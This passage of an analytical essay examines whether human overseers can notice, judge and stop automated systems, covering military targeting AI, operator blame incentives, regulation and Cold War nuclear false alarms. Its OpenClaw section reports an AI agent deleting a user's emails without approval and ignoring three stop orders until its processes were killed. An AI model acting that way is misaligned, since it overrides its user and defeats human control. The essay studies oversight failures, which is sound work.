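Maven's part in the strike is harder to establish. Planners entered the site into Maven under the wrong classification, and the site became one of the recommended targets for the first day. Officials told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff relied too heavily on the software and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, though it is unclear why they expected this. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

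Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, quotes different sources, who blame the analysts who built the target list. Albergotti adds that an AI comparison of old and new satellite images might have revealed the school. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, calls AI's role unclear. These accounts are compatible, because some people could have made the original mistake and others could then have relied on Maven to catch it. But nobody has publicly established whether Maven moved the school up the list or merely passed it along, or how long any reviewer spent on the target.

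More time with the same file would probably have led to the same answer. Reviewers would normally look over such a target in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike, but Albergotti notes that anyone with only outdated information would have had little reason to doubt this one. Reviewers needed a recent image, the analyst's note or an internet search, any of which might have alerted them within minutes. Central Command's civilian-harm team did not review the site, and the Los Angeles Times says it is unclear whether the team's checks would have raised questions.

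### Reviews of Lavender's targets

A very short review can also change what the reviewer checks. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine *+972* reported that the Israeli military used an AI system called Lavender to mark people in Gaza as suspected militants. The magazine's sources said officers often spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorizing a bombing, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) cites the magazine's findings that personnel often acted as a "rubber stamp" and that the system was wrong as much as 10 percent of the time.

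The Israeli military disputed this account. It said that it does not use AI to identify militants, that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and that its rules require analysts to examine each target independently. But that requirement doesn't show how long each examination takes. Records of how long officers had each file open would help to settle that.

If the magazine's figures are right, a list of 1,000 names could include 100 mistakes, and one officer could approve the whole list in less than six hours. Confirming that each target was a man would catch any women the system had marked, but even a careful check would miss every civilian man it had marked by mistake.

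### Whether AI gives people more time

Supporters of military AI argue that faster analysis leaves people more time to think. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in March that AI tools can do in seconds work that used to take hours or even days, according to the defense news site DefenseScoop. He also said that humans will always make the final decisions on what to shoot.

Whether people get more time depends on what happens to the number of decisions. If a staff works H hours a day on N targets, and preparing each target takes a hours, the time left to review each one is

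r = H / N − a

Suppose the staff works a total of 400 hours a day. These figures are invented, except for the tenfold increase in tempo, which matches CSIS's estimate.

| | Targets per day | Preparation per target | Review per target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 100 | 3 hours 30 minutes | 30 minutes |
| With AI, same tempo | 100 | 5 minutes | 3 hours 55 minutes |
| With AI, ten times the tempo | 1,000 | 5 minutes | 19 minutes |

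In this case, AI makes preparation 42 times faster, but the review of each target gets shorter when the tempo rises tenfold. The staff could handle up to 685 targets a day and still give each one the original 30 minutes. Above that number, they have less time for each decision than they had without AI.

The argument is right that AI can free up time for review, but the time has to be used that way. In Iran, much of it seems to have gone to faster operations. Work on target lists that had taken staff hours took several minutes with Maven, while the number of targets rose and the civilian-harm team shrank. Cooper described the goal as making decisions "faster than the enemy can react". That is an advantage in war, but a commander can't use the same minute both to strike sooner and to check for longer. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate,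 critics warn* that witnesses at a congressional hearing in September warned that AI targeting leaves less time to intervene.

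## Authority to stop the system, and who is blamed

A person can notice a problem, judge it correctly and act in time, but still fail because the machine does not stop. The fourth condition is that the person's decision takes effect. This requires a working stop mechanism, permission to use it and the courage to do so, which depends partly on how their employer treats people who stop a machine and turn out to be wrong.

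### The agent that kept deleting email

In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, asked OpenClaw, an AI agent running on a Mac mini, to go through her email. She messaged it from her phone. According to her posts, which Willison (2026) reproduces, she told it to suggest what to archive or delete but "don't action until I tell you to", and it started deleting emails anyway.

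Yue's screenshot shows that she asked the agent what it was doing at 6:00 p.m. She then wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept running commands to clear out old messages throughout, so Yue ran to the computer. She later told the agent that it had stopped only when she "killed all the processes on the host", as quoted in IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*. Only the fourth condition failed, since she had noticed the problem, judged it correctly and had time to send three orders.

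The requirement to ask for approval failed first. It existed only as a sentence in the agent's conversation. When a conversation grows too long for the model, the software compresses the earlier part, and Yue says this process, called compaction, lost her instruction. The same instruction had worked for weeks on a test inbox that was too small to trigger compaction. Compaction may not be the whole explanation, because Yue had also tried to delete every instruction to "be proactive" from the agent's files and thought she might have missed something, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*.

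Then the stop messages failed. Someone replied to Yue that the word "stop" would have aborted the task, and PC Gamer's *I had to run to my Mac mini* points out that she never sent that word by itself. That is a poor defense of the design, because a person in a hurry can't be expected to remember a command's exact wording. The developers soon added more stop phrases, which the Openclaw Newsletter lists as a change in version 2026.2.24. That version's number matches the day after Yue's post. The current list in OpenClaw's *FAQ* includes all three of Yue's orders. By default, the software treats other messages sent during a task as guidance for it, which is probably how it treated hers.

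Some retellings exaggerate the damage. In *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*, Ahmed (2026) quotes a speaker who said the agent deleted Yue's "entire inbox", but a command in the screenshot excluded recent messages and those on a list to keep. Windows Central mentions hundreds of deleted emails, a number that does not appear in the posts it quotes. All the direct evidence comes from Yue, and PC Gamer raised the possibility that the story isn't real, though the quick change to the stop phrases makes that less likely.

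Killing the processes worked because the operating system ended them without the agent's cooperation. A message to stop is much weaker because the model has to read, understand and follow it, and the model may be the part that has failed. After the incident, the agent wrote an apology and reported that it had saved a rule to get explicit approval before acting. That rule may survive compaction, but the agent still has to follow it.

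Stopping a system does not undo what it has already done. On the Ethiopian Airlines flight, the cutout switches disabled the software but left the stabilizer where the software had moved it, forcing the nose down. Designers therefore have to decide what state a stopped system should be in. An email agent can freeze, but a car on a highway or an aircraft in flight can't do so safely.

### Permission to stop

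Yue owned the computer and needed nobody's consent to intervene, but employees often need permission. Gaube and colleagues count authority, meaning access to the controls and permission to use them, as part of an overseer's ability to intervene. An organization can name someone an overseer without giving them both access and permission.

People overseeing an automated system can be unsure who should act. Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to an AI hiring system and found two formally designated overseers, each of whom might leave a problem to the other. The Securities and Exchange Commission found that Knight Capital had no supervisory procedures to guide staff through a serious technology incident. If a rule had named one person and the loss at which that person must halt trading, staff would not have had to decide who should stop trading and when during the emergency.

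### What an override costs the person who makes it

An operator with a working switch and clear permission may still hesitate. Let p be the chance that the machine is wrong, given what the operator can see. Let H be the harm if a wrong machine goes ahead and S the cost of stopping a machine that was right. Stopping is better for the public when

p × H > (1 − p) × S, or p > S / (S + H)

If the harm is 100 times as bad as a needless stop, the operator should stop the machine whenever the chance that it is wrong exceeds about 1 percent.

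The operator's own costs are different. Let R be the penalty for a wrong override, A the total blame for a wrong approval, and s the share of that blame that falls on the operator. An operator who considers only these costs will stop the machine when

p > R / (R + s × A)

With invented numbers, the threshold moves a long way.

| | Cost of a wrong override | Cost of a wrong approval | Stop if the chance of error exceeds |
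|---|---|---|---|
| The public | 1 | 100 | 1% |
| Operator who shares the blame with the machine | 10 | 5 | 67% |
| Operator who takes all the blame | 10 | 20 | 33% |
| Operator who shares the blame but is barely punished for overriding | 0.05 | 5 | 1% |

The operator in the second row will let the machine proceed even when it is more likely than not to be wrong, because blame for a wrong approval is shared, so the operator is blamed less for that than for wrongly stopping the machine.

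The thresholds match when R / (s × A) equals S / H, so the operator's penalties must have the same ratio as the harms. An employer usually can't achieve this by punishing wrong approvals, because no penalty for a worker is proportionate to a plane crash. Reducing the penalty for a needless stop is more practical. In theory, an operator who faced no penalty at all would stop the machine at the slightest doubt, which is a problem in jobs where stopping is expensive or dangerous.

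Operators also have consciences, and many would accept a reprimand to save a life. But the formula leaves out some pressures against overriding the system. Gaube and colleagues mention productivity targets that reward people for accepting AI outputs quickly. A correct override can also look needless, because the harm it prevented never happened. The Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov was reprimanded after a false missile warning in 1983, which suggests that even an officer who is right may be punished.

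Evidence from aviation suggests that removing a punishment won't by itself make people stop. Many airlines promise not to punish pilots who abandon a landing to try again. Yet the Flight Safety Foundation reported in 2017 that crews abandoned only about 3 percent of unstable approaches, even though airline policies generally require them to do so. Aviation is an imperfect comparison, because these pilots were mostly overriding their own plan to land, not a machine's decision, and most unstable approaches end safely.

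### The moral crumple zone

After a disaster, the operator may receive much more of the blame than anyone expected beforehand. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, compares the operator to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the person nearest to an automated system takes the blame for its failure despite having had little control over it, which protects the reputation of the system and its builders.

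One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a valve stuck open and the reactor lost cooling water. Public accounts emphasized the operators' mistakes. But a light on the control panel showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, and the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed.

The Tempe crash fits the idea less neatly because the operator deserved some of the blame. The operator had a working brake and steering wheel and was not watching the road. This makes it easy to overlook how much of the blame belonged to others. Much of the danger came from Uber's decisions about emergency braking, which the operator had not made. In 2019, prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber with a crime. They charged the operator with negligent homicide, and in 2023 the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years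 of probation.

Some companies blame the algorithm instead of the operator. Ahmed reports that Kate Crawford of the University of Southern California calls this "accountability laundering". In either case, the company has less reason to repair the design. Punishing operators more heavily might make them stop the machine more readily, as in the third row of the table, but it can't help someone whose stop button doesn't work, and it doesn't punish the managers who could have fixed the button.

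### What European and American rules require

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. An overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse the system's output, and bring it to a halt in a safe state with a "stop" button or similar procedure. Article 26 requires organizations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

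The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems were due to start on August 2, 2026, but an amending law that entered into force on July 27 postponed them, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. They now start on December 2, 2027, for systems used in areas such as recruitment, credit, policing and critical infrastructure, and on August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that a system already on the market when its rules start is covered only if its design changes significantly afterward, though systems for public authorities have a separate rule. So a hiring tool sold in November 2027 could run for years without a stop button. Articles 14 and 26 also don't address how an employer treats an overseer who stops the system and turns out to be wrong.

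The Act exempts military systems. In the United States, the main policy on these systems is Defense Department Directive 3000.09, last revised in January 2023. Weapon designers must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This standard does not require a human in the loop, and the appropriate level could be low for a system that intercepts incoming missiles. Operators must also have clear procedures for activating and deactivating a weapon's functions. Those who authorize or operate the weapons must do so with appropriate care and within the law of war (Garamone, 2023, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*).

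The directive is under revision. On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days, until September 3, to update the directive and required a review every year after that. Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to the defense secretary to warn against a hurried rewrite that would shorten testing or limit operators' judgment. No new version seems to have become public by early December, so the 2023 text is still the best guide to the rules. It is hard to tell from that text how the rules work in practice, and the Pentagon has said little about how it applies them to specific weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

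Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that in June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defense bill that would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law. But the Pentagon's targeting doctrine, revised in April without an announcement, describes a future move from systems in which people initiate actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story, quotes the document as saying that future wars may require "completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Both statements can be true, because the doctrine's passage is about the future and the official described current practice.

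The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials on ten military AI projects. Officials on three of them did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Some projects were at an early stage, and ten out of more than 300 is a small sample. But the Pentagon division that helps teach staff its responsible-AI guidelines had filled only three of its ten authorized positions by February.

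International law adds no specific duty to keep a person in control. In November 2026, the 128 countries in the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to "elaborate" an instrument on autonomous weapons by 2028, after some governments rejected the word "negotiate". The instrument may contain no legal obligations, according to Banner and Backbone's *No Binding Killer-Robot Rules Before 2028*.

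### Human control of nuclear weapons

The best-known diplomatic promise of human control came on November 16, 2024, when Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It was the first time the two countries' leaders had jointly said so. The statement is a political commitment that does not define control or provide a means of verifying compliance. Russia, which has the largest nuclear arsenal, took no part in it.

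The promise also covers only the decision itself. A government could keep it while using AI to interpret satellite data, estimate the chance of an attack and rank the possible responses. The president would still decide, but might have only minutes and no other source of information. Automation bias and lack of time would still be problems.

Military leaders have welcomed AI in such supporting roles. A few weeks before the Lima meeting, General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, said AI would improve the command's decision-making but must never make the decisions. That December, Congress declared it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear decisions requires positive human action.

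It is hard to know how far AI has entered nuclear command since then, because governments keep most of the details secret. There is no public evidence that any government has given an AI model the authority to launch. The American rules have become less settled, though. Biden signed a memorandum in October 2024, and the White House framework that accompanied it barred agencies from removing the human "in the loop". According to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*, Trump's June 2026 memorandum rescinded Biden's and ordered a new governance policy. That puts the framework's ban in doubt, although Congress's less specific declaration still stands. The rescission does not show that anyone intends to automate a launch decision.

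### Whether oversight rules make matters worse

Ben Green, in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), argues that such policies can do harm. Green examined 41 of them. Some restricted fully automated decisions, some protected officials' discretion to depart from an algorithm's advice, and some required the human contribution to be "meaningful". All of them depend on people being able to oversee algorithms, but Green concludes from the research that people mostly can't do what the policies require.

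Green concludes that human oversight policies fail to protect the public and help legitimize faulty systems. An agency that wants to use a controversial algorithm can answer critics by pointing to the official who reviews its output. The official then takes the blame for errors, and nobody has to show that the algorithm was fit for use. Green would require the agency to first justify the algorithm, including evidence that the proposed oversight works, and then submit that justification to public review.

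One part of this argument has some independent support. Teodorescu, Sun and colleagues (2025) note in *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* that people are more likely to trust an AI system when they hear that a human is involved in the decision. If hearing this is enough to raise trust, an agency can gain public confidence even with an overseer who catches no errors. It is harder to show that agencies would have abandoned their algorithms without this reassurance, because some might have used them with no reviewer at all, which could be worse.

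A common defense of human review is that it has purposes besides catching errors. Teodorescu and colleagues list dignity, legitimacy and accountability among the values it can promote, while accepting that people often oversee algorithms badly. For example, someone who has lost a disability benefit may want to explain their circumstances to a person who has to listen and give reasons, and a reviewer who corrects few mistakes can still do both.

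The reply is strongest for decisions about individuals who can appeal, and even then the reviewer must have the power to change the result. An official who approves every refusal in ten seconds gives the applicant no hearing or explanation. The reply is much weaker as a defense of relying on operators for safety, because holding a pilot accountable doesn't help the passengers if the pilot can't stop the dive. A government that wants human review for the sake of dignity should say so, and should not count the reviewer as a safeguard against accidents without separate evidence.

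Gaube and colleagues, whose framework came out of a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, try to specify what effective oversight requires. To monitor a system, overseers need access to the relevant information and the ability to detect warning signs in it and interpret them correctly. To intervene, they need authority, skill, willingness, an accurate picture of the situation and coordination with others. They also need an available intervention that addresses the risk without excessive effort, cost or danger. Yue had the authority and the will to stop her agent, but she had to go to another room to do it.

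This partly answers Green's objection. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe, so appointing an overseer is not enough. They tried their template on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis, and found gaps in responsibility. They did not measure whether filling those gaps reduced harm, which is the kind of evidence Green wants before deployment. They also acknowledge that real-time oversight may be infeasible for systems of many interacting agents, which may need built-in limits before deployment.

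## Nuclear false alarms and what they show

Green wants agencies to show that human oversight works before they rely on it. Much of the evidence about oversight of nuclear early warning is public because the United States has declassified memos, chronologies and counts from a series of false alarms in 1979 and 1980. The officers on duty had to notice each warning, judge within minutes whether it was real, and get other command posts to accept that judgment. No false alarm has led to a nuclear launch, so people who trust human operators with grave decisions often cite this record.

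These officers had an advantage over the operator in Tempe and the pilots of the 737 MAX, who had to act to prevent a disaster. The American warning computers could not launch anything, so a disaster would have required people to believe a false alarm and act on it.

### From the sensors to the president

*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater, 1980) describes how the United States expected to detect a missile attack. Satellites would detect the heat of the rocket motors soon after launch. Ground radars would then pick up the missiles, within minutes if they came from submarines and several minutes later if they came from the Soviet Union.

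Radar and heat-sensing satellites rely on different physics, so each is an independent check on the other, meaning that they do not fail in the same way. In October 1960 a radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon and generated a report of a missile attack, which staff quickly recognized as false, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). Those echoes would not have triggered a satellite that detects hot exhaust.

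Four command posts received the data. The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), in Colorado, collected all of it and sent its analysis to the other three: the Strategic Air Command (SAC) in Nebraska, which ran the bombers; the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon; and a backup center in Maryland. These three also had a direct feed from the satellites and from the radars that watched for submarine-launched missiles, so their officers could compare NORAD's analysis with some of the raw data.

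When the data looked threatening or ambiguous, the command posts held a telephone conference. There were three grades.

| Conference | Who took part | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display | Duty officers at the command posts | Decide whether a detection could threaten North America |
| Threat assessment | More senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Determine the nature of the threat and take first steps to protect the forces |
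| Missile attack | All senior leaders, including the president | Deal with a threat that persists |

Most of the lowest-level conferences were routine. Soviet test launches set off some of them, and duty officers quickly dismissed most of these because the missiles were generally flying in a harmless direction, as Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained to President Jimmy Carter in *False Missile Alerts* (1980).

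Officials had little time to respond to a missile warning. An intercontinental missile would take about 30 minutes to arrive, and a missile from a submarine near the coast could take much less. At 4 a.m. on October 3, 1979, the Pentagon telephoned Colonel William Odom, the military assistant to Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski. Odom told Brzezinski later that day, in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979), that a West Coast radar had reported "with high confidence" that a submarine had launched a missile that would land off Oregon. The radar had picked up an old rocket body that was about to fall out of orbit. Odom found the call "chilling" and wondered how to use the "remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022).

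### A simulated attack on live screens

Five weeks later, on November 9, screens at NORAD, SAC and the Pentagon all showed the same full-scale Soviet attack. Wright (2015) points out in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* that operators had seen false warnings before, but this one had the pattern of an attack meant to destroy command centers, bombers and land-based missiles.

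The apparent attack was a simulated Soviet strike that NORAD had been running on its computers with test software, and the simulated data got onto the live displays. Press reports blamed a staff member for loading the wrong tape, but the National Security Archive calls this a distortion, and NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the exact failure. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for such tests but didn't get the money for one.

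In *NORAD False Alarm*, Odom (1979) forwarded to Brzezinski the report Brown wrote for Carter, which describes the response. NORAD's staff could not immediately tell that the warning was false, so they started the alert procedures, and the Pentagon convened a threat assessment conference. Within 60 seconds, officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed evidence that did not fit a real attack. The satellites were working normally and had detected no launches. NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but the radars that should have been tracking them had found none. The conference concluded in less than six minutes that the warning was false.

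By then, ten fighters had taken off in response to the alarm, and so had the National Emergency Airborne Command Post, the plane from which a president would run a nuclear war. Neither the president nor the defense secretary was on board.

Accounts differ on whether the alert reached the nuclear forces. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group that campaigns on nuclear risks, reports that missile crews went on the highest alert and bomber crews boarded their planes. Defense Secretary Brown told President Carter that nobody activated any nuclear-armed aircraft or raised the alert level of any nuclear forces. Brown's account is probably more accurate because he wrote it within two weeks of the alert and could question the people involved, though he also wanted to reassure the president.

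The best-known story about the November alarm may be about a different night. Robert Gates, a former White House aide who later became defense secretary, told it in his 1996 memoir. In his account, Odom woke Brzezinski at 3 a.m. to report that 250 missiles were on their way, then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to strike back. One minute before Brzezinski intended to call Carter, Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems had detected nothing.

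In 2012 the National Security Archive dated this call to November 9. After more documents became public in 2020, Kimball revised *Nuclear False Warnings and the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019) to move the call to June 3, 1980. The hour fits the June alarm, which ran from 2:25 to 2:58 a.m. in Washington, and Odom listened to that night's conference, which he called "eerie" in a note quoted by the National Security Archive. But Kimball still attributes the alarm to simulation software, which caused the November alarm. Gates was retelling Brzezinski's account more than 15 years after the event, so the story may combine details from several nights. It is poor evidence of how close Carter came to a decision. But if the story is roughly right about either night, an adviser who was ready to recommend retaliation did not learn until the third call what the duty officers already knew.

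### Thirty-three minutes in June

The false alarms of 1980 began with a test message that was supposed to make the system more dependable. NORAD sent it constantly to the other command posts so that they could tell the lines were working. It had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. A faulty chip, worth less than 50 cents, started replacing some of the zeros with 2s at random. NORAD's own screens received their data by another route and showed nothing unusual, and its staff could not see what they were sending to the other posts.

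The first sign came on May 28, when the Strategic Air Command's display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds and the backup center's showed 9,000. Officers responded only by starting a technical investigation.

The serious alarm came on June 3. Podvig (2023) reconstructed the events in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms*, using the senators' report and declassified papers, which sometimes conflict. The table follows that reconstruction.

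| Minutes after the first false display | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | SAC's display shows 2 submarine missiles, and 18 seconds later 200 |
| 2 | SAC orders bomber and tanker crews to their planes to start the engines |
| 3 | NORAD reports that no sensor has detected anything |
| 4 | SAC's display has cleared, and crews shut down the engines but stay on board |
| 6 | SAC's display shows 2,020 intercontinental missiles |
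| 12 | The Pentagon's display shows 200 submarine missiles |
| 14 | The Pentagon convenes a missile display conference |
| 15 | NORAD assesses the information as false |
| 24 | The Pentagon upgrades the call to a threat assessment conference |
| 26 | Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off |
| 29 | NORAD gives a formal "no" |
| 32 | The conference ends |
| 33 | SAC ends its alert |

Soon after the first conference began, one display indicated that 220 intercontinental missiles had already landed, which a telephone call could have disproved. Hart and Goldwater report that all the command posts decided within minutes that the data were wrong. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow any pattern an attack would produce, and different command posts were seeing different numbers. Yet the alert continued for half an hour after NORAD's first all-clear, and the Pacific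 plane stayed in the air for several hours.

NORAD then restored its computers' June 3 configuration to try to reproduce the fault. On June 6 false missile warnings appeared again, and SAC again sent its crews to start their engines. This time the Pentagon's conference lasted only about two minutes, and nobody called a threat assessment conference. SAC still took 17 minutes to end its own alert.

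The chip may not be the whole explanation. Brown told Carter in July that NORAD could not make it fail again in tests. Podvig adds that a stray 2 doesn't explain the 9,000 missiles on one display in May or the 6 that appeared on another in June.

### Petrov and the five missiles

On September 26, 1983, Soviet satellites reported a missile launch from the United States, and then four more. The satellites had mistaken sunlight on high clouds for rocket exhaust. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty at the satellite command center, judged that the alarm was false. He later explained that "when people start a war, they don't start it with only five missiles."

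Popular accounts credit Petrov with saving the world. *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (The World, 2015) says that only a doubting officer stopped the Soviets from launching their missiles in retaliation. Kimball writes that Petrov refused to pass the alert to Moscow.

Both versions give Petrov more control than he had. When the computer classified a signal as a launch, it automatically sent the alarm up the chain of command, so Petrov could not have kept it from his superiors. He called them and reported that he judged the alarm to be false. The command centers of the early-warning army, the Air Defense Forces and the General Staff were all above him, and only the people at the top could decide to act.

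Soviet planners expected to absorb a first strike and retaliate with whatever survived, so the popular version is also wrong to assume that the Soviet Union was ready to launch as soon as its sensors detected an attack. During the 1980s the planners were working toward launching while an attack was still under way, but even then they would have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. The General Staff could at most have responded to the satellite warning by issuing a preliminary command, which would have prepared the forces to retaliate.

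Petrov still deserves credit for telling a superior that the computer was wrong. That took courage, because the system's designers took pride in having computers make the assessment. Nobody knows what the higher levels of command would have done if he had kept quiet or confirmed the attack. They would probably have found the mistake anyway, but a trained officer would already have endorsed it.

Petrov's reasoning would not work for every false alarm. He doubted the warning because five missiles made an implausible attack, but the screens at NORAD in November 1979 showed a very plausible one, and the same reasoning would have given an officer there no cause for doubt. Their sensors had detected nothing, which gave the American officers a better reason to doubt the warning. Petrov's reasoning could also lead an officer to dismiss a real attack that began with a few missiles aimed at command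 centers.

### Whether people were the safeguard

American officials concluded that the human part of the system had worked. After the November alarm, Brown told Carter that it had shown the value of designing the system so that human judgment can override computer mistakes. A week into June 1980, he was more worried about the computers but wrote in the U.S. Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980) that the "human safeguards" had worked well. Hart and Goldwater agreed that "the human part correctly evaluated" the false data and prevented any irrevocable reaction. They thought the country had come nowhere near starting a nuclear war.

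Nuclear false alarms give considerable support to the view that people can be relied on to intervene in time. Officers at several command posts correctly concluded that the alarms were false, usually within minutes, while their screens indicated that they might soon be killed. They did much better than the pilots in Mosier and Skitka's simulator, who all shut down a healthy engine because of one false warning.

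Podvig reads the same events less favorably. On June 3 the officers could see that the sensors had found nothing, but they kept responding to a display of random numbers. According to Brown, the sensor readings were on the same boards as the false data. Podvig sees no good reason to have convened the first conference, let alone upgraded it ten minutes later, if everyone was convinced that the numbers were wrong. The senators say the duty officer upgraded the call to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Podvig finds this "way too generous" and thinks the officers were working through their checklists, which had no entry for a system they didn't trust and whose behavior they couldn't explain.

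In *Missile Warning Incident*, Brzezinski sent Carter a Pentagon summary that praised the staff for performing "well and in accordance with established directions". Podvig criticizes the directions themselves.

Each side is right about a different part of the night. SAC's first order is easy to defend. Bombers on the ground would have had very few minutes to escape, and starting their engines did little harm and committed nobody to an attack. If a real attack would have destroyed the whole bomber force, even a small chance that the display was right justified the order. The order was harder to justify on June 6, when everyone knew the system was producing false messages and NORAD was trying to make it produce another. The escalation 24 minutes into the first alarm is harder still to defend, because by then NORAD had twice reported that there was no attack.

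But officers did not always follow procedure. During the radar alarm of October 1979, the rules technically required a higher-level call with Brzezinski, Brown and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. Odom wrote that the duty officers considered making the call but did not do so immediately. The rocket body turned out to be harmless, so their hesitation avoided alarming the three officials needlessly.

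Noticing was the easiest of the four conditions to meet, because the displays lit up. The officers also judged well, but each time some officers had evidence that had not passed through the faulty part. In November the false data reached NORAD's screens, and the direct feeds to SAC and the Pentagon showed that it was false. In June the false data reached SAC and the Pentagon, while NORAD's screens stayed clear. The officers needed only to compare two displays, which a simple program could have done, so some of the credit belongs to the engineers who gave the command posts separate feeds. If the fault had also affected the sensors, officers would have had to rely on their sense of what was plausible, as Petrov did.

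There was enough time because nobody had to make an irreversible decision. According to Gates, the president has three to seven minutes to order retaliation. The November conference took almost six minutes to reach its conclusion, so a president with only three minutes would have had to decide before it finished.

The fourth condition, making the decision take effect, caused the most trouble. NORAD had the best information and reported it early, but this did not end the alert, because SAC had its own procedure and only SAC could end it. A threat assessment conference automatically triggered other preparations, including those that put the Pacific plane in the air. The emergency command post plane near Washington also taxied into position, but a senior officer there told it to hold. Podvig thinks it reasonable to assume that both planes received the same order, in which case the different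 outcomes depended on the officer in charge.

Such precautions can also alarm the other side. In 1980, reporters asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers might detect an American alert and start one of their own. An official could not assure them that this wouldn't happen, and said "I hope they have as secure a system as we do".

### What 147 conferences can establish

Hart and Goldwater counted the conferences from January 1979 through June 1980.

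| Type of conference | Number |
|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | 3,703 |
| Missile display, to evaluate a possible threat to North America | 147 |
| Threat assessment | 4 |
| Missile attack | 0 |

Officers considered 147 possible threats, and none of them led to a conference with the president. This is a good record, but 147 trials can't establish that the chance of failure is tiny. If each event has a probability p of reaching the president by mistake, the chance that none of n events does so is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians often look for the highest p that would still produce a clean record at least 5 percent of the time. Setting

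(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

gives p ≈ 3/n, which they call the rule of three. For 147 events, the limit is about 2 percent. There were about 98 such events a year, so the record is compatible with as many as two mistaken calls to the president each year.

The true rate was probably lower, because the rule gives only an upper limit. The rule also assumes that the events were independent and equally risky, but a Soviet test flying away from America is much easier to dismiss than a screen full of incoming missiles. Adding easy cases to the count lowers the limit without making the hard cases any safer.

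The count also leaves out the most dangerous type of alarm. The 147 events were sensor detections, and before June 1980 nobody kept records of false data from the computers and communication lines. NORAD officials told the senators that such false data appeared perhaps two or three times a year. It caused two of the four threat assessment conferences, in November and on June 3. The other two were caused by real objects, the rocket body of October 1979 and a Soviet training launch in March 1980. So only about 1 percent of the sensor detections led to a threat assessment conference, compared with two of the four known computer alarms.

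With no failures in four trials, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 53 percent, calculated with the full equation because the rule of three is too rough for so few trials. Even that limit is too low, because the same component caused three of the four alarms, so the trials were not independent. We can therefore learn almost nothing from the record about how often a convincing computer fault would reach the president.

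In Russia, a false alarm did reach the president. On January 25, 1995, scientists launched a rocket from Norway to study the northern lights, and Russian radar operators thought it might be the start of an American attack. President Boris Yeltsin said afterward that he had activated his mobile nuclear command system. The alert ended within minutes. Alerting a president is still far from launching missiles, and this case shows that a false alarm can reach the head of state without leading to a launch.

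A longer record gives a tighter upper limit on the risk of a launch. No country has launched on a false warning in the 66 years since the moonrise alarm of 1960, so the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 4.5 percent a year. If the risk had been a steady 1 percent a year, there would still have been a 52 percent chance of no launches in that time. The absence of launches therefore can't rule out a 1 percent annual chance of nuclear war, which few people would accept.

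### The histories that nobody writes

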